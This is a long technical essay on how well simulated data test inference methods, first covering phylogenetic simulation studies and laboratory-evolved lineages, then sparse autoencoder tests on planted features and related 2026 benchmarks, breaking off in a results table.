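Trost, Haag and colleagues (2023), in *Simulations of Sequence Evolution*, measured how closely simulated alignments resemble real ones. They took DNA alignments from TreeBASE, a database of alignments from published studies, and protein alignments from HOGENOM, a database of gene families. They simulated one alignment for each real one, then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. For most comparisons they removed every column that contained a gap, which left 7,637 DNA and 6,971 protein alignments.

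The researchers developed two classifiers independently. One uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and works from about 23 summary measures, such as the proportion of sites that never vary. The other is a neural network that takes as input the proportion of each letter in each column. The researchers trained both on 90 per cent of the alignments and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times. The scores below are balanced accuracies, which average the percentage of real alignments labelled correctly with the percentage of simulated ones labelled correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

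| Model that generated the data | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| DNA: JC | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| DNA: GTR (a separate rate for each pair of letters) | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DNA: GTR+G (rates also vary between sites) | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| DNA: GTR+G+I (some sites also never change) | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| DNA: GTR+G+I, gaps copied from the real alignment | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| DNA: GTR+G+I, simulated gaps | 0.94 | 0.97 |
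| Protein: Poisson (all changes equally likely) | 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Protein: LG (rates estimated from many real proteins) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Protein: LG with 256 amino-acid profiles | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Protein: LG, 256 profiles, varying rates | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Protein: LG, 256 profiles, varying rates, simulated gaps | 0.99 | 0.996 |

Four other models gave similar results. The network's scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same data to decide when to stop training and to measure accuracy. Even so, for every model, at least one classifier could clearly distinguish the simulated alignments from real ones, and adding complexity often didn't help. Letting different protein sites favour different amino acids is biologically sensible, but it made the simulations easier for the network to detect.

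In 14 of the 15 collections, the most useful feature for gradient boosting was the correlation between the numbers of changes at neighbouring sites. Real alignments have stretches that evolve quickly and others that evolve slowly, whereas changes in the simulated alignments are spread more evenly. When Trost and colleagues removed this measure and five related ones, accuracy on the GTR+G data fell from 0.89 to 0.65, and on the GTR+G+I data to 0.61.

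This clue probably matters little for the shape of the tree. A standard likelihood program multiplies the probabilities of the columns, so the result depends on how often each pattern occurs, not on the order of the columns. Haag (2025) illustrates these pattern counts in *Novel Applications of Machine Learning and Data Science Methods in Evolutionary Genomics* with four sequences of nine sites that contain only seven distinct patterns. Clustered rates could still make the tree seem more certain than it is, since the program's measures of confidence also assume independent sites.

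Other differences would remain after shuffling. Real DNA alignments have more sites that never vary than simulated ones, even those simulated under GTR+G+I, which has a parameter for such sites. Parsimony trees built from the same alignment also differ from each other more when the alignment is real. In proteins, the overall proportions of the amino acids distinguish simulated alignments from real ones. A simple logistic regression that used only these proportions scored above 0.94 on the models with several profiles, although the 256 profiles came from HOGENOM data. The same approach scored 0.51 on DNA simulated under GTR+G+I, which is no better than chance.

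The researchers had to simulate along inferred trees, so errors in those trees may explain some of the accuracy. For the gapless protein data, they inferred all the trees under LG, even when they simulated under another model, but they doubt that this explains the wrong proportions.

### Choosing a model on simulated and real data

A classifier can detect a difference that has no effect on tree-building, so it is also necessary to compare how methods behave on the two kinds of data. Abadi, Azouri and colleagues (2019), in *Model selection may not be a mandatory step for phylogeny reconstruction*, did this for the step in which biologists choose a substitution model. Two common criteria are

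AIC = −2ℓ + 2K

BIC = −2ℓ + K ln n

where ℓ is the highest log-likelihood that the model can reach, K its number of parameters and n the number of sites. The model with the lowest value wins. With 1,000 sites, an extra parameter costs 2 points under AIC and 6.9 under BIC, so BIC tends to choose simpler models. The two criteria chose different models for 62 per cent of 7,200 real alignments.

For each real alignment, Abadi and colleagues simulated a counterpart under one of 24 models, with parameters estimated from the real data. They then used model-selection criteria to choose among the same 24 models. AIC and BIC led to different trees in 8 per cent of the simulated data sets and 21 per cent of the real ones.

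If two methods give different trees for 8 per cent of the simulated alignments, their success rates there can differ by at most 8 percentage points. On the real alignments their success rates could differ by up to 21 points, and nobody can check because the true trees are unknown. A near tie on the simulated data is therefore weaker evidence of a tie on real data than it looks.

To address this problem, the researchers made three more sets of data with generators more complex than any model they fitted. In the first, the substitution model varied between sites. In the second, the rates at individual sites also came from real alignments instead of a gamma distribution. The third used a codon model, which treats DNA letters in groups of three because each group codes for one amino acid. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each approach found exactly the true branching order.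 The last two columns show the results of using the most complex and the simplest of the 24 models for every data set, without model selection.

| Generator | AIC | BIC | Always GTR+I+G | Always JC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 24 fitted models | 50.5 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 48.3 |
| Model varies between sites | 50.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Model varies, rates from real data | 50.6 | 50.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
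| Codon model | 36.5 | 35.8 | 36.4 | 35.4 |

The first two changes made almost no difference. The codon model cut the success rate by about 14 points, which the paper attributes to the model's complexity. But that set also contained only 1,000 protein-coding genes, so the choice of genes may have contributed. AIC and BIC performed almost equally well throughout.

The choice of criterion thus still mattered little for the tree after a substantial change of generator, although the trees were less accurate. Ancestral sequences were also harder to reconstruct with the second complex generator. On average, 34 per cent of the letters were wrong, compared with 25 per cent on the original simulations, but again the criteria hardly differed. Even with the complex generators, the criteria disagreed about the tree less often than on real alignments, so the generators still lacked something that makes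 real data harder.

### Three programs change places

*Performance assessment of phylogenetic inference tools using PhyloSmew* (Höhler, Haag and colleagues, 2025) compared programs instead of criteria. RAxML-NG, IQ-TREE2 and FastTree2 all search for a tree with a high likelihood, but FastTree2 is faster and searches less thoroughly. The researchers simulated about 20,000 DNA alignments from trees and parameters that users of two web servers had obtained with their own data. Nobody knows how many of those users had uploaded simulated data. The simulation and all three programs used the GTR model with varying rates, so the test was an inverse crime with respect to substitutions. The researchers also ran the programs on 5,000 real alignments from TreeBASE.

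On the simulated data, the three programs came about equally close to the true tree, with FastTree2 slightly ahead on the most difficult alignments. On the real data, RAxML-NG did best, IQ-TREE2 was marginally behind, and FastTree2 did clearly worse. In a statistical test of fit to the real alignments, FastTree2's trees were not significantly worse than the best known tree for 96 per cent of the easiest alignments, but for only 79 per cent of those of medium difficulty. For RAxML-NG, the figure was more than 99 per cent in both groups.

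Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. The true trees for the real alignments are unknown, so Höhler and colleagues used the highest-likelihood tree that any program had found, including in 100 separate RAxML-NG searches. This favours programs that search thoroughly for high likelihood, but the tree with the highest likelihood isn't necessarily the most accurate. On the simulated data, RAxML-NG's trees had a higher likelihood than the true tree on average, at every level of difficulty. When the researchers also scored the simulated data against the highest-likelihood tree, FastTree2 fell behind there too. The gaps between the programs were still smaller than on real data, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole contrast.

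Gaps in the alignments may explain some of the rest. In another experiment, the researchers simulated along the best known TreeBASE trees and copied the gaps from the matching real alignments. RAxML-NG was now the most accurate program even when they scored it against the true tree. The substitution model was still shared, so the order of the programs depended on some other part of the generator, possibly the gaps or the trees, since both had changed. In the experiments of Trost and colleagues, the gradient boosting classifier also had the most trouble with copied gaps.

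### Evolution that changes along the tree

Some quite drastic violations of the fitted model do no visible harm. Standard models assume that the same substitution process operates on every branch and that letter frequencies stay constant over time. In *Phylogenetic Accuracy Under Non-stationary and Non-homogeneous Conditions*, Naser-Khdour, Minh and Lanfear (2026) simulated alignments that broke these assumptions in two ways, basing the rates and frequencies on estimates from 32,666 pieces of real alignments. They then inferred the trees with standard models.

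In the first scheme, each branch inherits part of its process from its parent branch and draws the rest at random. The settings range from a process that never changes to an unrelated process on every branch. Across 19,800 simulations, the amount inherited had no detectable effect on accuracy, and the program found exactly the right branching order about a quarter of the time at every setting.

In the second scheme, two distantly related groups share a process that differs from the one on the rest of the tree. The program found the right tree about 20 per cent of the time when the processes were the same, but this fell to zero as the difference between them grew. Estimates of branch lengths also became much less accurate. As in the four-species example from the parsimony dispute, random differences between branches reduced accuracy less than systematic ones. If two distantly related groups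 drift towards the same letters, their sequences become similar for a reason other than common descent.

How reassuring the first result is depends on which scheme is closer to real data. Naser-Khdour and colleagues describe the mild violations as more realistic, but also note that stronger violations were associated with larger tree errors in an earlier study of real data. From this they infer that real violations are probably closer to the second scheme. Both schemes gave every site the same rate, so the study can't show what happens when rates also vary between sites.

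Salles and Domingos found similar evidence of robustness for machine learning. In *Choices that matter*, they trained classifiers to choose among five histories of population splitting and migration. Classifiers trained on JC data alone still assigned the correct history an average probability of at least 0.87 when the test data mixed JC with two other models. But the test data were simulated too, all under the same history, so a classifier biased towards that history would also have done well.

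### When a classifier no longer sees the difference

In *SimTeller*, a thesis deposited in July 2026, Zeng starts each simulation from an ancestral sequence reconstructed from a real alignment, instead of a random one, and uses a mixture of substitution models. Zeng estimated the parameters and root sequences for 30,773 real DNA alignments. The existing classifiers, developed from the work of Trost and colleagues, generally failed to distinguish these better simulations from real alignments.

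That is a sign of progress, but those classifiers were trained to recognise older simulations, so their failure may only mean that the new simulations lack the flaws they had learned to detect. Zeng applied a stricter test by training new classifiers on the new simulations, and reports that they worked more reliably than the old ones on several independent test sets, so some detectable differences apparently remain.

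In the earlier results, the DNA alignments with copied gaps scored 0.77 with one classifier and 0.97 with the other, so the score depends heavily on the classifier. Simple summary statistics are even less reliable as a check. In both schemes of Naser-Khdour and colleagues, the proportion of the letters G and C varied between sequences about as much as in real data, yet one scheme did not harm tree inference and the other ruined it.

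Even if no classifier could tell simulated alignments from real ones, that wouldn't be enough to make them a good test of a tree-building program, because a classifier is given only the alignment, not its tree. If someone took real alignments and declared an arbitrary tree to be the true one for each, no classifier could tell them from other real alignments, but they would be worthless for testing the program. The test requires the right relationship between tree and alignment, which is unknown for natural species.

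### Lineages with a recorded history

Researchers can record the true tree as evolution happens in the laboratory. Hillis, Bull and colleagues did this in 1992 with T7, a virus that infects bacteria. They grew it with a chemical that causes mutations, split the population at recorded times, and ended with nine lineages. All five reconstruction methods they tried found the correct tree among the 135,135 possible unrooted trees.

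The test was fairly easy because the lineages split at regular intervals, which avoids the very unequal branches that can mislead parsimony. Macmillan Learning's *Figure 16.5 The Accuracy of Phylogenetic Analysis* suggests making the problem harder by varying the number of generations between splits and adding more splits, and mentions later experiments that varied the conditions.

In *An experimental phylogeny to benchmark ancestral sequence reconstruction*, Randall, Radford and colleagues (2016) evolved the gene for a red fluorescent protein by copying it with an error-prone process. They kept one or two mutants from each round, building a tree with 19 tips, 17 known ancestors and 833 mutations. They then used five procedures to reconstruct the ancestral proteins from the sequences at the tips, and all five got about 98 per cent of the amino acids right.

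The researchers also made the wrongly reconstructed proteins and measured their properties, which a sequence simulation can't do. Allowing rates to vary between sites reduced the number of wrong amino acids only from 72 to 71, but it reduced the average error in brightness from 51 to 42 per cent. All five procedures missed a green ancestor in one lineage, where a mutation turned the protein from red to green and a reversal soon turned it red again.

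Randall and colleagues gave the procedures the true tree, so their experiment did not test tree-building. The data come from real molecules, but people still designed much of the process. The copying errors fell more or less at random along the gene, much as the substitution models assume, and the researchers chose which mutants survived, partly to balance mutations that alter the protein against those that don't. There were no insertions or deletions, so the test omits the gaps that may have changed the ranking of the programs in the study by Höhler and colleagues. Each such experiment also takes a great deal of work and yields only one tree, which is not enough to measure the small differences between methods that simulations can detect with thousands of alignments.

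## The first test of sparse autoencoders on planted features

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks, like biologists who study natural species, have no known answers to check their results against. The field's first test of one of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), therefore used artificial data with known answers. The data and the SAE shared most of their assumptions, and the SAE did much better on this data than on a real language model.

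### Features and superposition

A language model represents a piece of text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The list at one point in the network is called an activation vector. Researchers want to identify which properties of the text this vector encodes, for example that the text is in French or mentions a dog. They call these properties features.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activation vectors. The network adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by a strength:

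x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_h d_h

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and cᵢ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is inactive. A space of 256 dimensions has room for only 256 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more features than that through superposition, in which the directions are not quite at right angles.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do this. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5 per cent of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as its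 neighbour with strength 0.31. This interference does little harm if few features are active at once, and the network can filter out small false readings. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

If real networks use superposition, finding their features is an inverse problem. The active features and their strengths are the cause, the activation vector is the data, and the sum above is the forward model. When there are more features than dimensions, many sets of strengths give the same vector. Sparsity, the assumption that only a few features are active, can make the answer unique. *Explaining Taking Features Out of Superposition* gives an example with three features in a plane. If only one is active at a time and strengths are positive, every data point lies on one of three rays, and the ray identifies the feature.

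The problem is harder than CT in one respect. In CT the matrix A is known, but here the directions are unknown too and have to be learned from many activation vectors. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network trained to reproduce its own input. Its first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a list of J non-negative numbers:

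f = ReLU(Ex + e)

The matrix E and the vector e are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f belongs to one latent. The second layer, the decoder, uses these numbers as strengths and adds up learned directions:

x̂ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_J w_J + b

The directions wⱼ together form the dictionary, and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimise

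‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_J)

averaged over the data. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, makes it costly to use many latents at once, and α sets its weight. The directions have to keep length 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

Like other forms of regularisation, the penalty distorts the answer. If a single latent has to reproduce the number 2 and α is 1, the loss (2 − f)² + f is smallest at f = 1.5. The SAE therefore underestimates the strength by a quarter, although the direction can still be exactly right.

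### Recovering 512 planted features

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on this method, based on work at the AI safety company Conjecture. They had doubted that such a simple network would find the true features, because it might learn other directions that reconstructed the data equally well. To test this, they planted features in artificial activation vectors.

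They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, so there were twice as many features as dimensions. About five features were active in each vector, with strengths drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and some features were active much more often than others. The data set contained about 15 million vectors.

The generator was also meant to make some features tend to occur together. It drew correlated probabilities for the features, then decided separately for each feature whether it was active. A reader pointed out that this correlates only the probabilities, so once they are known, the presence of one feature is no evidence about another's. The point was accepted in a reply in the comments. If the same probabilities applied to the whole data set, the features were independent.

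The researchers scored recovery with the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each planted direction, they found the most similar learned one, then averaged these best similarities:

MMCS = (1/h) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, wⱼ)

A perfect dictionary scores 1. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.2, since even unrelated directions overlap a little and the score uses the best match.

With 512 latents, recovery was good for α from about 0.03 to 0.3. It remained almost complete for dictionaries up to eight times the true size, although the score slowly declined. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* later reproduced the results with independent code.

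The score favors large dictionaries because it counts only the latent that best matches each planted feature. With 4,096 latents, more than 3,500 could be duplicates or meaningless without lowering the score. The score also leaves out the strengths, so it can't show whether the penalty causes them to be underestimated.

### What the generator and the SAE shared

The generator's formula is almost the same as the decoder's:

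x = Σ cᵢdᵢ

x̂ = Σ fⱼwⱼ + b

In the 2022 experiment, they were even more alike, because that SAE had no offset b and the generator added none.

| Ingredient | Artificial data | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Weighted sum of fixed directions, no noise | Weighted sum of fixed directions |
| Strengths | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| Number active at once | About 5 | Kept low by the penalty |
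| Number of directions | 512 | 512 in the first experiments |
| How often each feature is active | Varies between features | No assumption about individual features |
| Source of the directions | Drawn at random | Learned from the data |
| Source of the strengths | Drawn at random | Estimated by a one-layer encoder |

The first four rows make the test an inverse crime in Wirgin's wider sense. The researchers also used their knowledge of the truth in the settings, since they knew how many features there were and judged α by comparing the learned directions with the planted ones. They recognized that they could not do this with a real network.

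The SAE could still have failed, because it had to learn 512 directions of 256 numbers each, and the loss had no term for matching them to the planted ones. In Siltanen's first deconvolution test, by contrast, the method already had the exact matrix. The SAE test is closer to fitting the Mk model to anatomical characters simulated with it, where the simulation and the fit share the form of the model but the tree and branch lengths are unknown.

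Theory gives some reason to expect a unique answer in such cases. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is more than 2m, no vector has two different descriptions with at most m active features. For 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the spark is 257, so a vector has at most one description with up to 128 active features, and five is far below that limit.

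That condition assumes the dictionary is known. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that enough random samples normally determine the dictionary too, apart from the order and scale of its directions. For h features with exactly k active at a time, in randomly chosen combinations, it is sufficient to have

(k + 1)/β × (number of ways to choose k features from h)

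samples, where β is the accepted chance of failure. With h = 512, k = 5 and β = 0.01, this comes to about 170 trillion. The SAE learned the directions from about 15 million vectors, so the guarantee asks for far more data than the method needed. It also covers only what the data determine, and doesn't promise that an SAE will find the answer.

The encoder is the main obstacle because it has to estimate the features' strengths in one step, whereas most sparse coding algorithms repeatedly revise their estimates. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, whose true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The paper's simplified SAE, which has no biases and no L1 penalty, returns 0.3, 0 and 0 even though it uses the correct directions.

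Equal amounts of the three features cancel out, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same vector, and no method could recover the missing 0.3 of each from that vector alone. The simple encoder also made an avoidable error, because a better one could have found 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Cui and colleagues prove that the strengths can be fully recovered when the features are so sparse that more than one is almost never active at once. Errors in the strengths don't contradict the 2022 result, because MMCS measures only the directions.

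The test was the first of its kind in interpretability but not in machine learning. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues had already studied ReLU autoencoders on sparse, non-negative mixtures of planted directions in *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017). They proved that, under certain conditions, the loss is nearly flat close to the true dictionary, and their experiments suggested that it has a local minimum there. These results don't show whether training from a random start would reach that minimum, which the 2022 experiment tested. Rangamani and colleagues also state that they did not tie the data to the network's architecture, apart from assuming knowledge of a few parameters. This is true of the encoder, but their decoder has the same form as the model that generated their data.

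### When a shared formula is not enough

A more recent test shows that an SAE can fail badly even when the decoder and the generator match. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) planted 256 random features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active on average and strengths between 1 and 2. The SAE again had a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and a decoder without an offset. A feature counted as recovered only if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

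None of the 200 training runs recovered all the features, and only 0.42 per cent of features had a match. The median best similarity was between about 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, while random directions would give about 0.34. The SAEs still reconstructed the data almost perfectly, though they used 10 to 28 times the proportion of latents that the planted features would have required. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

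Model error can't explain this failure, because the decoder could have represented the data exactly. Any 64 of the planted directions should also be linearly independent (a spark of 65), which would make any description with up to 32 active features unique. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure also produced no full recovery.

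Interference may be part of the explanation. Suppose the encoder measures each vector along the planted directions. Random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, or 0.06 in 256 dimensions and 0.125 in 64. Given the number and strengths of the active features in each experiment, the typical interference is about 16 per cent of an average feature's strength in the 2022 data and 36 per cent in Plascencia's. It would be much harder for a one-layer encoder to distinguish active from inactive features in Plascencia's data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise suggests that the usual encoder is too simple to learn the standard solutions to sparse coding problems.

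The penalty may also have been too weak. Under Plascencia's loss, even the largest penalty tried, 0.01, would reduce an isolated strength of 1.5 only to 1.49. But similarity was lower at 0.01 than at 0.003, so a stronger penalty might not have helped.

### Three indicators tried on a language model

For real activations, nobody can calculate the MMCS with the true features, so Conjecture's researchers looked for signs of success that don't require knowing those features. They found three that seemed to work on the artificial data, then tried them on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters.

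The first was the number of dead latents, those that never become active. On the artificial data, these were very rare until the dictionary had more latents than the data had features or the penalty was too strong. In the language model's second layer, even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents. Taken at face value, this implied more than 100,000 features, although the researchers stressed that the evidence was very weak.

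They called the second indicator "loss stickiness". On the artificial data, the reconstruction error and the L1 term both stayed roughly constant over a range of α values, and recovery was good in that range. On the language model, the combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 latents and looked flat at around 32,000, but it had no clear peak like the one on the artificial data.

The third indicator compared dictionaries of different sizes. The reasoning was that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so directions that appear in two dictionaries are probably the true ones. On the language model, the dictionaries agreed much less than on the artificial data and often contained quite different directions.

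Even on the artificial data, the third indicator may not have identified the right dictionary size. *Explaining Taking Features Out of Superposition* points out that agreement seems to have been highest for a dictionary with half the true number of features. A possible reason is that a small dictionary learns the most common features, which all the larger dictionaries also learn. Agreement would then show that the learned directions are real, but not that the dictionary is complete.

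Conjecture's researchers wrote that the language-model results were "sufficiently different from the toy data that they demand further, clarifying experiments". They couldn't tell whether they had chosen the right settings, let alone found the true features. They had hoped that using three indicators would reveal when one of them failed, and the inconsistent results did warn them of a problem. But agreement would not have been conclusive either, because they had checked all three indicators on the same generator. If the artificial data lacked some property of real activations, that could make all three wrong.

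Their possible explanations included dictionaries that were too small, too little training, noise, stronger superposition and the wrong correlations or frequencies. Features might also not have fixed directions. The random directions were also a mismatch, because they had both negative and positive coordinates, while activations from this part of the language model are usually positive.

### Was it just a lack of training?

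A few months later, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's *Minor sparse coding update* changed both the artificial data and the language model. The artificial data had eight times as many features as dimensions, and the feature frequencies followed a different distribution. The language model was far smaller, with 64-dimensional activations. The plots of dead latents and of agreement between dictionaries now looked much more alike for the two kinds of data. The researchers also stopped using loss stickiness.

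*A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* suggests that severe undertraining caused the earlier mismatch. This is plausible, but both the artificial data and the language model had changed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Similar plots also don't establish that the learned features are correct. The researchers tried to label a random sample of 31 latents and marked six as responding, or possibly responding, to several unrelated things.

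*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* found that agreement between dictionaries rose with more training, but so slowly that it was unclear whether they would ever fully converge. The average also combined two distinct groups of latents. Some had an almost identical counterpart in a larger dictionary, while others were no more similar to their best match than random directions would be.

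The replication also explained why larger dictionaries had seemed to need a larger α in the original report. The original code divided the L1 term by the number of latents, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each one. Without this division, the same α worked for a wide range of sizes. A reader of the original report had already suspected this from the plots for the artificial data, and a reply in the comments confirmed that the code divided the term.

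Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* provides some support for the undertraining explanation. On activations from a small network trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error settled by the 20th pass through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries trained from different starting points kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. A researcher who stopped when the error levelled off would see much less agreement between dictionaries than longer training could produce.

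### Two features or one

More training can't help if the data don't distinguish the planted features from other directions. Suppose that two features at right angles are always active together and always have the same strength c. They contribute c(d₁ + d₂) to the activation vector. An SAE can reproduce this with two latents of strength c, at a penalty proportional to 2c. It can also use one latent with the direction

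w = (d₁ + d₂)/√2

and strength √2c, about 1.41c. The reconstruction is identical and the penalty is 29 per cent lower, so the loss favours the single composed feature.

In a test with planted features, this counts as a failure because the composed direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each planted one, even though it describes the data perfectly. As with Wirgin's mirror, more than one answer fits the data exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together without additional assumptions.

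Sometimes the original network has already merged the features. When the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues lacked room for both features in a correlated pair, they stored only the combination (d₁ + d₂)/√2. An SAE trained on the activations of such a network could not recover the difference between the two features, because the activations did not contain it.

The choice of planted directions can even be arbitrary. Suppose an experimenter plants four features in a plane, pointing right, left, up and down. Every data point contains one horizontal and one vertical feature of equal strength, so all the points lie on the two diagonals. Planting the four diagonal directions and activating one at a time could produce exactly the same data. An SAE that learns the diagonals has found a simpler description of the data, and no one could tell from the data which four directions the experimenter planted.

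If the two strengths instead vary independently between 0 and 1, the points fill a square evenly, with sides parallel to the planted directions. The data then contain a trace of those directions, which a method that looked for independently varying strengths could use. But the SAE's own assumptions still favour the wrong answer, because its L1 penalty is slightly lower on average with the diagonals. For a point with strengths a and b, the penalty is a + b with the planted directions, which averages 1. With the diagonals, it is √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages 0.94.

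When features sometimes occur alone, the sparsity penalty for the planted directions falls relative to that for the diagonals. A single feature of strength a incurs a penalty of a when represented by its own direction, but √2a when represented by two diagonals. If more than about 22 per cent of the points contain only one feature, the planted directions have the lower average penalty. In Conjecture's data, an average feature was active in about 1 per cent of the vectors. If two such features were independent, each would appear without the other in about 99 per cent of the vectors containing it, so the generator largely avoided the problem of the diagonals having the lower penalty.

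Real features may often be less independent. A text about a dog is also about an animal, so the feature "dog" might never be active without "animal". An SAE could then use one latent for "animal" and another for the combination, which would lower the penalty whenever both were active. Plascencia included nested pairs like this, and in one setting every feature belonged to one. None of the 200 runs merged a pair as the theory predicts. Since the SAEs also failed to recover the planted features, comparing the penalties of two idealized solutions may not show what training will produce.

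## Benchmarks of planted features: what success and failure show

Conjecture's artificial data contained 512 nearly independent features. Benchmarks from 2026 contain thousands, and in one, the features depend on each other, as researchers expect of features in a language model. Most SAEs recover these features only partly, although the data are weighted sums of fixed directions, as the SAEs assume. How much we can infer about language models from this failure depends on where the test is harder than the real task and where it is easier.

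### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The directions are random, with a small adjustment to reduce overlap. On average, a feature's closest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.15 with it, ignoring the sign. The generator makes each activation vector in five steps:

1. Draw a normally distributed number for every feature, with slight correlations between features.
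2. Switch on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. A feature meant to fire 5 per cent of the time has a threshold of 1.64, for example. The intended rates range from 40 per cent down to 0.05 per cent.
3. Switch off every feature whose parent is off. If several children of the same parent are on, keep one at random.
4. Give each active feature a strength, on average between 4 and 5, and scale each child's strength by its parent's.
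5. Add up the directions multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant offset.

The parents and children imitate nested concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". Each of the 128 family trees has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, for a total of 10,880 features. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree. About 34 features are active at a time.

Conjecture's generator correlated only the features' probabilities of firing, whereas step 2 correlates the firing itself. With the standard settings, though, the numbers for two features typically have a correlation of only about 0.05, positive or negative, so most of the dependence between features comes from the family trees.

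### What the SAEs recovered

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million activations, each with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. The standard SAE uses the L1 penalty. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. A BatchTopK SAE keeps only the largest latent values across a batch of activations, so that a chosen number of latents, k, is active per activation on average. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs each activation four times, using its first 128, 512, 2,048 and then all 4,096 latents, which encourages the earliest latents to learn common, general features. A Matching Pursuit SAE selects its latents one at a time.

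The benchmark measures feature recovery with two main scores. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different planted feature and averages the cosines, so duplicate latents don't help. F1 treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. It combines precision P, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, with recall R, the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches:

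F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Logistic regression probes, simple classifiers trained with the true labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The two averages don't cover exactly the same features, because each latent counts towards whichever feature it matches best. Still, the probes show that one direction and one threshold per feature are enough to detect most of the common features almost perfectly, and the SAEs, which had no labels, did not find detectors that good.

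### The case for a lower-bound test

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs were designed for sparse sums of fixed directions, so one that fails on such data is unlikely to work on a language model, whose activations may not have this form. This argument resembles the earlier point that failing a same-model test is more informative than passing one.

They also list five findings about language models that the benchmark reproduces. Several come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs trained on language models.

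- Matryoshka SAEs score well on feature quality despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on feature quality.
- SAE latents detect concepts less well than supervised probes.
- A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform almost equally well.

We would expect some of this agreement from almost any generator. Latents that fire more often usually catch more occurrences and raise more false alarms, and classifiers trained with labels usually beat those trained without. The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs are better evidence, because good reconstruction and good features could easily have gone together in artificial data.

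The lower-bound argument also requires that the artificial task is no harder than the real one in any way that matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304-dimensional activations. But they acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how strongly the features should depend on each other. If real features overlap less, an SAE could fail the benchmark and still work on the language model.

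### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a simpler generator that poses a harder problem. They planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy or correlations and about 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the generator.

In one version of the data, every feature fired 0.625 per cent of the time. In the other, the rates ranged from about 0.0003 per cent to 6 per cent. The researchers tested three of the SAE types above, as well as TopK SAEs, which keep exactly k latents for every activation.

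| SAE | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

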